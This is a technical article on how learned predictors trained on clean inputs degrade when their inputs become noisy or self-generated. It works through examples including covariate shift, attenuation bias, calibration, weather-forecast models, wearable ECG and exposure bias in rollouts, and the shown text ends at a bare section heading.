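# Distribution drift in deployed learned predictors: what happens when clean training inputs give way to noisy or self-generated ones

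## Clean training inputs, degraded inputs in use

A learned predictor is a function that engineers fit to recorded examples so that it can turn an input into a prediction. It might predict tomorrow's temperature from today's weather measurements, or use a robot's present posture to predict its posture a fiftieth of a second later. Some predictors also output an uncertainty, such as an interval around the predicted value. The recorded examples tend to come from good instruments or a trusted simulation. Inputs in use are often worse, because sensors age or because no fresh measurement exists and the predictor must use its own earlier outputs. Distribution drift is a change in the data that a predictor receives after training, and input-quality drift is the kind in which the inputs get worse while the task stays the same.

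### What a low test error covers

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the target (the value that the predictor should output) and $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ for the training distribution, meaning the frequencies with which such pairs turn up in the recorded data. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, for example by the squared difference between prediction and target. Training adjusts the predictor $f$ until its average loss over the recorded pairs is low. Developers then repeat the calculation on a test set, a share of the recordings that they kept out of training. The result estimates the average loss over the training distribution:

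$$R_{\text{train}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The mean error on a test set weights each kind of input by its frequency. Suppose a predictor is off by 0.1 on ordinary inputs and by 10 on a rare kind that makes up one recording in ten thousand. Its mean absolute error on the test set is about 0.101, barely higher than on ordinary inputs alone. If the rare kind comes to make up half of the inputs in use, the mean error rises to about 5, even though the predictor has not changed. If the recordings contain no inputs of the rare kind, the test error does not measure the error on them. The usual guarantees of learning theory assume that inputs have the same distribution in training and in use. Without that assumption, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), good performance on the training data guarantees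 nothing about performance on another distribution.

The way developers split their recordings into training and test sets can hide the problem. *Breath-Dx* (2026) is a benchmark for electronic noses, arrays of gas sensors that screen breath samples for disease. The sensors' responses change gradually with age, contamination and surroundings. A random split puts samples from the same week in both sets, so the test set shares the sensor condition of the training set, and the estimated performance is too high.

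### Covariate shift and changes in the target relation

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$: how often each input occurs, and how the target depends on the input. Covariate shift is a change in the first factor alone,

$$P_{\text{train}}(x)\neq P_{\text{use}}(x),\qquad P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x).$$

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. As an example of covariate shift, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program was never trained on drawings. *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) defines concept drift as a change in the probability of a label given the input, so that $P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\neq P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)$. For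 example, if two collections of office photographs use the label "desk chair" for different kinds of furniture, the same picture can have a different correct label in each.

Covariate shift doesn't change which predictor is best. Errors arise because the trained predictor saw too few examples from the new region or is too simple to fit both regions at once. Under concept drift, even a previously perfect predictor becomes wrong. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), for instance, uses "pure covariate drift" only when the target relation is unchanged, and "covariate drift" for any change in the inputs. From here on, "covariate shift" always means the pure case.

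### Why a degraded input is a special case

A clean input is of the same quality as the predictor's training inputs. A degraded input is of lower quality, either because it is noisy or because it contains the predictor's own earlier outputs. Degradation changes how much information the input contains about the true state of the world, but it doesn't change the quantity to be predicted or how that quantity depends on the true state.

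Amos Storkey gives the standard formal account in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). He assumes an idealised input $x_0$ that nobody observes. The predictor receives $x=F(x_0)$, and the map $F$ may differ between training and use while $P(y\mid x_0)$ stays fixed. Storkey calls this domain shift. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same construction in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* and call it measurement shift. One of their examples is hospitals with different scanners.

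Input-quality drift can change how the outcome depends on the input the predictor receives, so it is not strictly covariate shift in that input. Suppose that a predictor computes a building's heating demand from the outdoor temperature, and that the true temperature is 4, 6 or 8 degrees, each equally often. In training the thermometer is exact. In use it reads 2 degrees too low, right, or 2 degrees too high, again equally often. A reading of 8 can now come from a true 8 or a true 6, with equal probability, so the average true temperature behind it is 7. Heating demand still depends on the true temperature as before, but the demand that goes with a *reading* of 8 has changed. Many authors still classify such cases as covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists blurred camera images and worn sensor mountings as examples of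 distributional shift. Calling these cases covariate shift is harmless as long as one remembers that $P(y\mid x)$ may have changed along with $P(x)$.

The same list contains a software module that expects Celsius and receives Fahrenheit. This, too, changes $F$, and it can wreck a prediction, but no information has gone missing: anyone who knows about the mix-up can convert the numbers back. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, work with a model of clinical measurement that separates the two effects. In simplified notation, a practical measurement $W$ relates to a more exact one $X$ by

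$$W=\psi+\theta X+\varepsilon .$$

A replacement blood glucose monitor with a different factory calibration may add a constant $\psi$. Heavier people tend to under-report their weight more, which makes $\theta$ smaller than 1. Repeated readings from one bathroom scale scatter by a random $\varepsilon$. A clinician who knew $\psi$ and $\theta$ could undo the first two distortions exactly, but could not remove the scatter from a single reading. An input is degraded in the full sense when information is lost in this way, although real instruments usually combine all three effects.

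Luijken and colleagues also consider errors that depend on the outcome, as when patients with a disease recall their medical history better than healthy people do. Storkey's account doesn't cover such errors, because the measurement then carries information about the target that the true input lacks. They also note that error-free measurement is rarely feasible, so the "exact" measurement is only the more precise of the two available. Clean inputs may likewise contain plenty of noise, and are clean only relative to the inputs that come later.

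### Noise from outside: a worn sensor

Low-cost air monitors in New York City show how a model's inputs can degrade from outside causes. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability* describes a network of these monitors with electrochemical sensors, whose signals a fitted model converts into pollutant concentrations. Engineers commonly fit such a model by placing the monitors beside a reference station for a short period, often a month. The sensors then age as their water-based electrolyte runs down, and the manufacturer gives them a usable life of roughly two years. The nitrogen dioxide sensor also has a filter that removes ozone, which lasts roughly 400 days at the average ozone level of a calibration site in Queens. After that, the sensor increasingly responds to ozone as well as nitrogen dioxide.

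The fitted model is the same as on the day of installation, but its input, once a signal of nitrogen dioxide alone, now also responds to ozone. This change does not affect the actual amount of nitrogen dioxide in the air. The share of the signal due to ozone cannot be determined from a single reading. The error also varies with the weather and the season, as ozone does, so it is neither a fixed offset nor independent noise from one reading to the next.

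### The predictor's own outputs: a simulator that steps forward

Inputs can also degrade without a faulty instrument. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (Etienam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to replace a physical simulation of an oil reservoir. The reservoir model has 113,344 cells, and its state $x_n$ at step $n$ consists of the pressure and the shares of water, oil and gas in every cell. Thirty steps cover 3,298 days of production. The network $G_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, takes the current state, rock properties, well settings and the time as inputs, and outputs the next state.

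The conventional simulator supplies complete histories for training. Each pair of neighbouring states makes one example: the network receives $x_0$ and learns to predict $x_1$, then receives $x_1$ and learns to predict $x_2$. This practice, called teacher forcing, trains each step on the true history instead of the network's own outputs. Even if the network predicts $x_1$ poorly, the next example starts from the true $x_1$.

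Once the network replaces the simulator, true intermediate states no longer exist. The network receives the starting state and then steps forward from its own last output:

$$\hat{x}_0=x_0,\qquad \hat{x}_{n+1}=G_\theta(\hat{x}_n),$$

where the hat marks a predicted state and the notation leaves out the rock properties, well settings and time, which still come from outside. Repeated prediction of this kind is a rollout, or closed-loop prediction, and its number of steps is the horizon. The first step has a clean input. From the second step on, the input is self-generated, and it contains whatever error the network made before. The mismatch between training on true histories and predicting from self-generated ones has the name exposure bias.

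A predictor's input can become self-generated gradually. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studies a network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot from its last 32 states, each made up of 45 numbers, and the commands to its joints. The robot's controller runs at 50 steps a second, so a 100-step rollout covers two seconds of walking. If the window of 32 states slides forward one step at a time, the second prediction uses 31 recorded states and one predicted state. By the 33rd prediction, all the states in the window are predicted, and only the joint commands still come from outside the network.

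Etienam and colleagues put the mismatch into a pair of averages. Over histories of $T$ steps, teacher-forced training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\ell\big(G_\theta(x_n),\,x_{n+1}\big)\Big],$$

whereas the loss that counts in deployment is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{use}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\ell\big(G_\theta(\hat{x}_n),\,x_{n+1}\big)\Big].$$

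Training and deployment have the same targets but different inputs. The training loss is averaged over true states, and the deployment loss is averaged over predicted ones. One-step error is the error of a single prediction from a clean input, while rollout error is the error after many steps of feeding the model's outputs back in as inputs.

*AR Forcing* (2026), a paper on predictive models for robot navigation, has a more compact version. Let $f_\theta(c)$ be the expected loss for an input context $c$. Training minimises the average of $f_\theta(c)$ over contexts from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and use incurs the average over contexts from the distribution $p_\theta$ that the model itself generates. How far apart these averages can be depends on the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any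 one event. If the loss lies between 0 and some ceiling $B$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}[f_\theta(c)]-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f_\theta(c)]\big|\le B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(p_\theta,p_{\text{data}}).$$

The bound is reassuring when the distributions nearly coincide. When they do not overlap, the distance reaches 1 and the bound allows any loss up to the ceiling, however well training went.

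The subscript in $p_\theta$ indicates that the input distribution depends on the predictor's parameters. In a rollout the predictor generates its own inputs, so every change to its parameters changes the inputs it will later receive. A worn air monitor, by contrast, ages in the same way whichever model converts its signal. The errors in a rollout also have a different structure. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on simulating sand-like materials, contrasts small, independent random disturbances with a model's own errors, which are correlated in space and time. If a simulator puts one particle slightly too far to the left, it will probably misplace the neighbouring particles too, and do so again at the next step.

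### Uncertainty and calibration

Many predictors output a spread of plausible values along with a best estimate. Suppose the building's predictor gives a heating demand of 8.0 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilowatts. If its errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so the 95% interval runs from 7.02 to 8.98 kilowatts.

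Part of this uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the target itself. Occupants may open different windows on two days with the same outdoor temperature, and more temperature recordings would not remove the resulting scatter. The other part is epistemic and comes from what the predictor has not learned. If the recordings contain no day below minus 10 degrees, the predictor has to extrapolate there, and a few cold weeks of data would help a great deal. According to Singh, the robot simulator's code computes two quantities that correspond to these parts: the variance each network outputs for its own prediction, and the disagreement between several networks. The correspondence is rough because networks with the same gap in their training data can agree on a wrong prediction.

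Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the inputs available. For someone who has only the unreliable thermometer, the scatter in its readings adds randomness that more data cannot remove. A predictor that learned its aleatoric uncertainty from exact temperatures accounts for the effect of the windows but not for the thermometer's scatter.

Calibration is agreement between the stated uncertainty and the actual errors. The simplest test is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Out of 1,000 predictions with 95% intervals, about 950 intervals should contain the true value. If the errors are Gaussian, intervals of one standard deviation to either side should contain about 68% of true values, which is the standard Singh uses for the robot. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a crude predictor can have perfect coverage if its intervals are suitably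 wide, and a precise one can have intervals that are far too narrow.

Coverage, like test error, is an average over a distribution of inputs, so good coverage on clean inputs does not guarantee good coverage on degraded ones. Suppose the intervals for the building had the right coverage in testing, but poorer temperature readings then double the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 1.0 kilowatts while the predictor still outputs 0.5. The nominal 95% intervals still extend 0.98 kilowatts to either side of the prediction, but they now contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

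## What noisy inputs do to a predictor trained on clean ones

The heating example simply assumed that poorer readings doubled the error. A model with a single input makes it possible to calculate the damage. Let

$$y=2x+e,$$

where $x$ is the true input, with variance 1, and $e$ is scatter in the target, with variance 0.25. Both are Gaussian with mean 0, and they are independent of each other. Given enough clean recordings, training finds the slope 2 and the predictor outputs $2x$. Its errors are the values of $e$, which have a standard deviation of 0.5, so its 95% interval is ±0.98, as in the heating example.

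In use, an instrument delivers $w=x+u$. The noise $u$ has variance 0.25 and is independent of $x$ and $e$. The predictor now outputs $2w$, and its error is

$$y-2w=e-2u,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y-2w)=0.25+2^2\times 0.25=1.25.$$

The slope doubles the input noise, which quadruples its variance. Input noise with the same variance as the scatter in the target therefore makes the error variance five times as large as with clean inputs. The standard deviation of the error rises to 1.12, and the interval of ±0.98 contains only about 62% of the true values.

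### How much of the loss is recoverable

For noisy inputs, 2 is no longer the best slope. A predictor with slope $b$ makes the error $(2-b)x+e-bu$, which has variance

$$(2-b)^2+0.25+0.25\,b^2 .$$

This is smallest at $b=1.6$, where it equals 1.05. The noise added 1.00 to the error variance, and using the best slope removes only 0.20 of that. The other 0.80 remains because the reading doesn't fully determine the true input, which still has a variance of 0.2 once the reading is known. That variance is multiplied by 4, the square of the true slope. Because all the variables are Gaussian, no nonlinear function of the reading does better. Averaging two independent readings of the same input, however, would halve the noise variance and lower the best achievable error variance to 0.69.

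An extreme reading is probably extreme partly because of noise, as with the thermometer reading of 8 degrees, so the best slope is smaller than 2. When the reading is 2, the true input averages 1.6 and the target averages 3.2, but the clean predictor outputs 4. Its interval contains the target about 53% of the time at that reading, compared with 66% at a reading of 0.

| Slope | Input | Error variance | Coverage of ±0.98 | Half-width needed for 95% |
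|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | clean | 0.25 | 95% | 0.98 |
| 2 | noisy | 1.25 | 62% | 2.19 |
| 1.6 | noisy | 1.05 | 66% | 2.01 |
| 1.6 | clean | 0.41 | 87% | 1.26 |

No single slope is right for both clean and noisy inputs. Correcting the slope without also widening the interval raises coverage only from 62% to 66%.

### Attenuation in the statistical literature

Statisticians know the slope of 1.6 from errors-in-variables regression, in which the inputs used for fitting already contain measurement error. A straight line fitted to many pairs of $w$ and $y$ has a slope of about 1.6, although the true relation has slope 2. In general the fitted slope is the true one multiplied by

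$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true input and $\sigma_u^2$ that of the noise. This is the attenuation factor, here $1/1.25=0.8$. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) gives a factor of about 0.90 when the noise has a third of the standard deviation of the signal, and 0.50 when the two are equal. Infinitely many training examples would not remove the effect. Errors in $y$ don't cause it, since they add scatter without tilting the line.

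Whether attenuation is a fault depends on the purpose. An epidemiologist estimating how strongly an exposure affects a disease needs the slope 2, while someone predicting $y$ from the next noisy reading needs 1.6. *Causal Dantzig* (2017), which uses the same relation $Y=2X+\varepsilon$ as an illustration, notes that the smaller coefficient by definition gives the best linear prediction from the noisy input, so a forecaster can ignore attenuation. That holds as long as the noise is the same in fitting and in use. A predictor trained on clean inputs lacks the attenuation it needs when its inputs become noisy.

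According to *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), an error in one input variable typically biases the slopes of all the inputs, unless that variable is uncorrelated with the rest. This bias is useful for prediction because a model refitted on noisy data relies more on accurate inputs that carry some of the same information. A model fitted on clean data does not make this adjustment.

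The shrinkage also depends on how the noise arises. Suppose a study assigns every resident the average pollution of their district. True exposures then vary around the recorded value, and the deviations are independent of the recorded value rather than of the true exposure. Under this kind of noise, known as Berkson error, a slope of 2 remains right and only the interval has to widen. Correcting a predictor for noise therefore requires knowing the noise's structure as well as its size.

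### Nonlinear predictors

For a predictor $f$ with many inputs and outputs, the slope becomes a Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. If the noise $u$ is small, then

$$f(x+u)\approx f(x)+J\,u .$$

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which holds the variance of the noise in each input and the covariances between them. The noise then adds approximately

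$$J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$$

to the covariance of the outputs. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) derives this from the rule for linear transformations of a random vector. In the linear example $J=2$ and $\Sigma=0.25$, and the product is the 1.00 found above. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) applies the rule layer by layer inside a neural network. It is exact for the layers that only multiply by weights and add constants, whatever the distribution of the noise, and approximate for the nonlinear functions between them.

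Correlations between the noise in different inputs, given by the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, can greatly change the output variance. If a predictor adds two inputs, each with a noise variance of 0.25, independent noise contributes 0.5 to the output variance and perfectly correlated noise contributes 1.0. If the predictor subtracts one input from the other, the perfectly correlated noise cancels. Noise with a nonzero mean $m$ shifts the output by about $Jm$, and in a predictor with thousands of inputs such shifts can add up, whereas independent noise would average out. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) reports that the learned weather model produced nonsensical forecasts within a few steps when the experimenters added noise with a nonzero mean to its starting state. An accumulation of such shifts may be part of the reason.

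The first-order formula describes only the spread. Curvature adds a bias, which to second order is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x+u)]-f(x)\approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H\,\Sigma)$$

for each output, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Take $f(x)=x^2$ and noise of variance 0.25. The average prediction is too high by 0.25 at every $x$. The spread depends on where the input lies: at $x=3$ the first-order variance is $6^2\times 0.25=9$, while at $x=0$ the derivative vanishes and the formula gives zero, although the true variance there is 0.125. For large noise or strong curvature it is safer to run the predictor on many randomly perturbed copies of the input. Another option, which *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) develops, is to calculate the mean and covariance through each layer without a linear approximation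 or sampling.

Two predictors with similar errors on clean inputs can have very different Jacobians. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) compares forecasts that weather models make from the same initial state with and without strong artificial noise. Aurora and SFNO largely removed the noise and then produced realistic fields, but the noise severely disturbed the predictions of AIFS and GraphCast. This ranking may not hold in operational use, because real differences between weather analyses look nothing like independent noise at every grid point.

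### Why the stated uncertainty does not respond

Many networks output a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $s^2(x)$. Training typically minimises

$$\tfrac12\log s^2(x)+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,s^2(x)}$$

averaged over the recorded pairs. At each $x$ the best value of $s^2(x)$ is the mean squared error among training examples with that input. In the linear example this is 0.25 everywhere. When a noisy reading arrives, the network computes $s^2(w)$, which is again 0.25. A reading of 1.3 from a worn instrument is the same number as a reading of 1.3 from a good one, so no function of the reading alone can give them different variances.

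Noise may be plainly visible in an image or a long signal, but a network trained on clean data has seen no examples that link grain to larger errors. Its variance output for grainy inputs is therefore an extrapolation that may go up or down. Engineers who know the instrument's noise covariance can add the propagated term themselves. In the linear example, the variance becomes $0.25+1.00=1.25$, and an interval of ±2.19 again covers 95% of the true values. This interval is wider than the ±2.01 that the best predictor would need, because the slope is still wrong.

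Classifiers have the same problem with their probabilities. Suppose a network reduces each photograph to a score $s$, and in training the scores of cats scatter around +1 and those of dogs around −1, both with variance 0.25. If cats and dogs are equally common, the correct log odds of a cat (the logarithm of the probability of a cat divided by that of a dog) are $8s$. Now suppose grainy photographs raise the variance of the scores to 1. The correct log odds fall to $2s$, but the network still computes $8s$. At a score of 0.5, it outputs a 98% probability of a cat when the correct probability is 73%. About three quarters of the grainy photographs get a confidence of at least 98%, but the network is right on only 91% of those. Noise can push a score away from the boundary between the classes as easily as towards it. Blur may instead pull scores towards zero and lower the confidence, so image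 corruption benchmarks include many kinds of damage.

Luijken and colleagues found this overconfidence in simulated clinical models. They measured it with the calibration slope, which comes from regressing the actual outcomes on the model's log odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. When measurements had more random error in use than in the fitting data, the median slope was 0.38, at which a stated risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 70%. The models also became worse at ranking patients by risk. Refitting on the noisier measurements brought the slope back to 1 but did not restore the ranking, because the noise had removed information that separates the patients. Models fitted on noisy measurements and then given precise ones produced probabilities that were too cautious.

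### Weather forecasters started from operational analyses

Weather services have measured how much learned forecasts worsen when the input source changes. Most learned global forecasters train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by blending old observations with short-range forecasts (*The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, 2023). ERA5 arrives too late for live forecasting. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at about five days for the preliminary version and two to three months for the final one. A live forecast therefore has to start from an operational analysis, which a weather service computes from the latest observations and its own physical model.

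An operational analysis differs from ERA5 in offsets and rescalings as well as scatter, much as two clinical instruments differ from each other. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) gives a resolution of about 31 km for ERA5 and about 9 km for ECMWF's current operational analysis, so the input unfamiliar to the predictor may well be the more accurate one.

*Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (Subich, 2024) tested GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecaster, on all of 2023. The table gives root-mean-square errors for geopotential at 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up, and temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up.

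| Forecast | Starting analysis | Geopotential, day 1 (m²/s²) | Temperature, day 1 (K) | Geopotential, day 10 (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, original | ERA5 | 47.7 | 0.64 | 745 |
| GraphCast, original | Canadian | 83.5 | 1.35 | 796 |
| GraphCast, fine-tuned | Canadian | 50.9 | 0.70 | 779 |
| Canadian physical model | Canadian | 57.8 | 0.84 | 859 |

With the Canadian starting state, the original model had a 75% higher day-1 error in geopotential and did worse than the physical model it might have replaced. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, it did better than the physical model. The fine-tuning used two and a half years of Canadian analyses and took about 37 days on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly two and a half years on a single accelerator for the original training.

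Fine-tuning removed about 93% of the day-1 increase in mean squared geopotential error, whereas the best slope in the linear example removes 20%. Most of the accuracy lost on the Canadian data evidently came from a mismatch that new data could correct, and little from missing information. One large mismatch was in stratospheric humidity, which has a different mean and much larger variability in the Canadian data. Subich had to replace the constants that centre and scale the inputs before training could make good progress.

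The 93% figure probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning somewhat. Subich scored each forecast against the analysis from which it started, so differences between ERA5 and the Canadian analysis of the same weather added to the original model's measured error. Recent training data also helped regardless of their source, since the same fine-tuning on ERA5 lowered the day-1 error from 47.7 to 43.5. With 43.5 as the baseline, fine-tuning on the Canadian analysis recovered about 86% of the increase in error.

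Seo and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy with newer models. They ran 24 forecasts spread over 2023, starting Aurora from the analysis of the American Global Forecast System without retraining the model. The day-1 error in the height of the 500 hPa level was 12.17 metres, compared with 5.95 metres when Aurora started from ERA5. By day 9 the errors were 84.43 and 79.10 metres, so the difference was small relative to ordinary forecast error. Every forecast was scored against ERA5, so part of the day-1 gap is again disagreement between two estimates of the atmosphere.

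They then kept the model fixed and adjusted the starting state until the model's output agreed better with real observations. Using observations from the starting time reduced the day-1 error to 9.16 metres, and adding observations from six hours later reduced it to 6.62 metres. The later observations contain information that the original input lacked, so the second figure reflects both better adaptation and better data.

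ECMWF prepares its model for the change of source during training. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe training the model first on ERA5 and then doing all the fine-tuning on operational analyses, which they report gives better forecasts than the earlier schedule. The sub-seasonal version's skill still depends on the analysis used for fine-tuning, and the developers keep a companion model trained only on ERA5. Choosing between these two models is like choosing between the slopes 2 and 1.6.

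### Heart signals from wearable devices

The noise in wearable heart monitors is closer to the pure noise of the linear example. *From one to twelve* describes a network that reconstructs the twelve standard traces of a hospital electrocardiogram from a single one. The developers trained it on clinical-grade signals, then tested it with artificial noise added to imitate a consumer device. The correlation between reconstructed and true traces was 0.673 on clean signals, 0.674 when the noise had about a third of the signal's power, and 0.611 when the noise and signal had equal power.

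This result may overstate the predictor's robustness, because correlation ignores the scale of the output. In the linear example, $2w$ and $1.6w$ have the same correlation with $y$, so correlation cannot detect an output that is too large by a constant factor. It also doesn't measure whether the predictor's stated uncertainty is accurate. The developers caution that simulated noise does not replace real wearable recordings.

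On recordings from a real armband, the effect of noise was larger. *From wrist to heart*, a review, cites a 2020 experiment in which heartbeat detection was 61% accurate on the raw signal and 92% accurate after a network removed noise from it. This gain is compatible with the limit in the linear example because a heartbeat spans many samples and has a familiar shape, so neighbouring samples supply information that a single noisy value lacks. According to the review, most such studies measure signal quality, and it remains uncertain whether cleaner traces reduce false alarms or change treatment.

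## What self-generated inputs do to a predictor

In the linear example, an instrument added noise of constant size to every input. In a rollout, the predictor's own errors replace that noise, and how much they degrade its predictions depends on whether they shrink, persist or grow from one step to the next.

### Error growth from step to step

Let $F$ be the true rule that turns one state into the next, so that $x_{n+1}=F(x_n)$, and let $G$ be the learned predictor. Write $e_n=|\hat{x}_n-x_n|$ for the rollout error after $n$ steps. Adding and subtracting $G(x_n)$ gives

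$$e_{n+1}=|G(\hat{x}_n)-F(x_n)|\le |G(\hat{x}_n)-G(x_n)|+|G(x_n)-F(x_n)|.$$

The last term is the one-step error from a clean input. Suppose it never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The term before it is the predictor's response to the error already in its input. If moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance, this term is at most $Le_n$, and

$$e_{n+1}\le L\,e_n+\varepsilon .$$

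The rollout starts from the true state, so $e_0=0$. Applying the inequality $N$ times gives

$$e_N\le \varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{N-1}),$$

which equals $\varepsilon\,(L^N-1)/(L-1)$ when $L\neq 1$ and $N\varepsilon$ when $L=1$. The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 0.01.

| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
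| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With $L=0.9$, old errors fade and the bound levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-L)=0.10$. With $L=1$ they persist, and with $L=1.1$ they grow by 10% per step. Halving the one-step error when $L=1.1$ delays the growth by only about seven steps, since $1.1^{7.3}\approx 2$. Actual errors usually stop growing once the predicted state is no closer to the true one than a randomly chosen state would be, so a bound of 1,378 means only that the forecast may have become worthless.

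Adding and subtracting $F(\hat{x}_n)$ instead gives an inequality of the same form, but $L$ is then the sensitivity of the real system, and $\varepsilon$ has to cover the one-step error at predicted states. A test on clean inputs doesn't measure how the predictor responds to errors in its input, which the first bound depends on, or how accurate it is at states it generated itself, which the second depends on.

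You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, study predictors that a planner uses to try out sequences of actions. Their states have many components, so a matrix $A$ replaces $L$, and the worst-case amplification over $H$ steps becomes $\sum_{i<H}\lVert A^i\rVert$. This sum can be large even when every error eventually fades. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

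Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but each step also adds the error in the second component to the error in the first. A constant one-step error of 0.01 in the second component alone eventually produces an error of 1.0 in the first, ten times the limit for a single component with $L=0.9$.

In the control experiments of You and colleagues, the trained models' success rates spanned fourteen percentage points, but one-step validation error did not distinguish the better models from the worse ones. Errors at unfamiliar states do more harm in planning than in simple forecasting, because a planner picks the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost and so favours sequences whose cost the model underestimates.

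### Random error and directed bias

The bound allows for the case in which all errors push in the same direction. To see how much this matters, keep the sign of the error and write $d_{n+1}=L\,d_n+r_n$, where $r_n$ is the new error at each step. Suppose one predictor always has $r_n=0.01$, while another has independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Both have a root-mean-square one-step error of 0.01. After 50 steps they are far apart:

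| $L$ | Error with constant bias | Standard deviation with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 2.6 |

At $L=1$, bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, and random error in proportion to its square root. Most predictors have both. If the bias is a tenth of the random scatter, it raises the one-step root-mean-square error by only 0.5%, yet after 100 steps the two contribute equally. It therefore helps to report the average *signed* one-step error separately, though this average does not include any bias that appears only on self-generated inputs.

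Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, show such a bias. In training, the network receives real images with a known amount of added noise, but in use it receives its own partly cleaned image. Yu and Zhan (2025), in *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, added noise to real images, let the model remove it, and compared the intermediate images with real ones at the same noise level. The self-generated images had less energy (the mean of their squared values) than the real ones. The deficit built up throughout the process in the coarse structure but became clear only near the end in the fine detail.

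Yu and Zhan trace the deficit to the network's estimate of the finished image, which is weaker than the real image and weaker still when the input is self-generated. This resembles the attenuation in the linear example, where the best prediction from a noisy input was smaller than the clean relation would give. A bias with a known direction is easier to correct than independent errors, which no fixed factor could cancel. Yu and Zhan correct it without retraining by amplifying the coarse and fine parts by chosen factors at each step. The neutrino solver in the section on recalibration is also biased in one direction.

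### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy, a function that chooses an action in each state, on an expert's recorded decisions. A driving policy, for instance, learns from a human driver who stays on the road, but must then steer from wherever its own earlier steering has taken the car. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the performance gap between such a policy and the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps.

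The result assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $\varepsilon$ is the policy's average probability of a mistake *in the states that the expert visits*. It assumes nothing about what happens after a mistake. Until its first mistake, the policy is in states that the expert would also have reached, so the chance of a first mistake at step $t$ is at most the error rate $\varepsilon_t$ there. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1. Over $T$ steps the expected extra cost is at most

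$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T^2\varepsilon .$$

For $T=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 25. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum on the left gives a tighter bound of 12.75. If errors did not cause further errors, the expected cost would be 0.5.

The quadratic growth is in the total loss over all steps. In the recursion with $L=1$, the error at step $n$ is at most $n\varepsilon$, so the total over $N$ steps is at most $\varepsilon N(N+1)/2$, which is also quadratic. If the policy returns to the expert's path within $k$ steps of each mistake, the total is roughly $kT\varepsilon$, which is linear in $T$ and equals 2.5 in the example with $k=5$. Whether a rollout behaves more like the quadratic or the linear case depends on what the predictor does in states that its training data don't cover.

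### Is exposure bias only a distribution mismatch?

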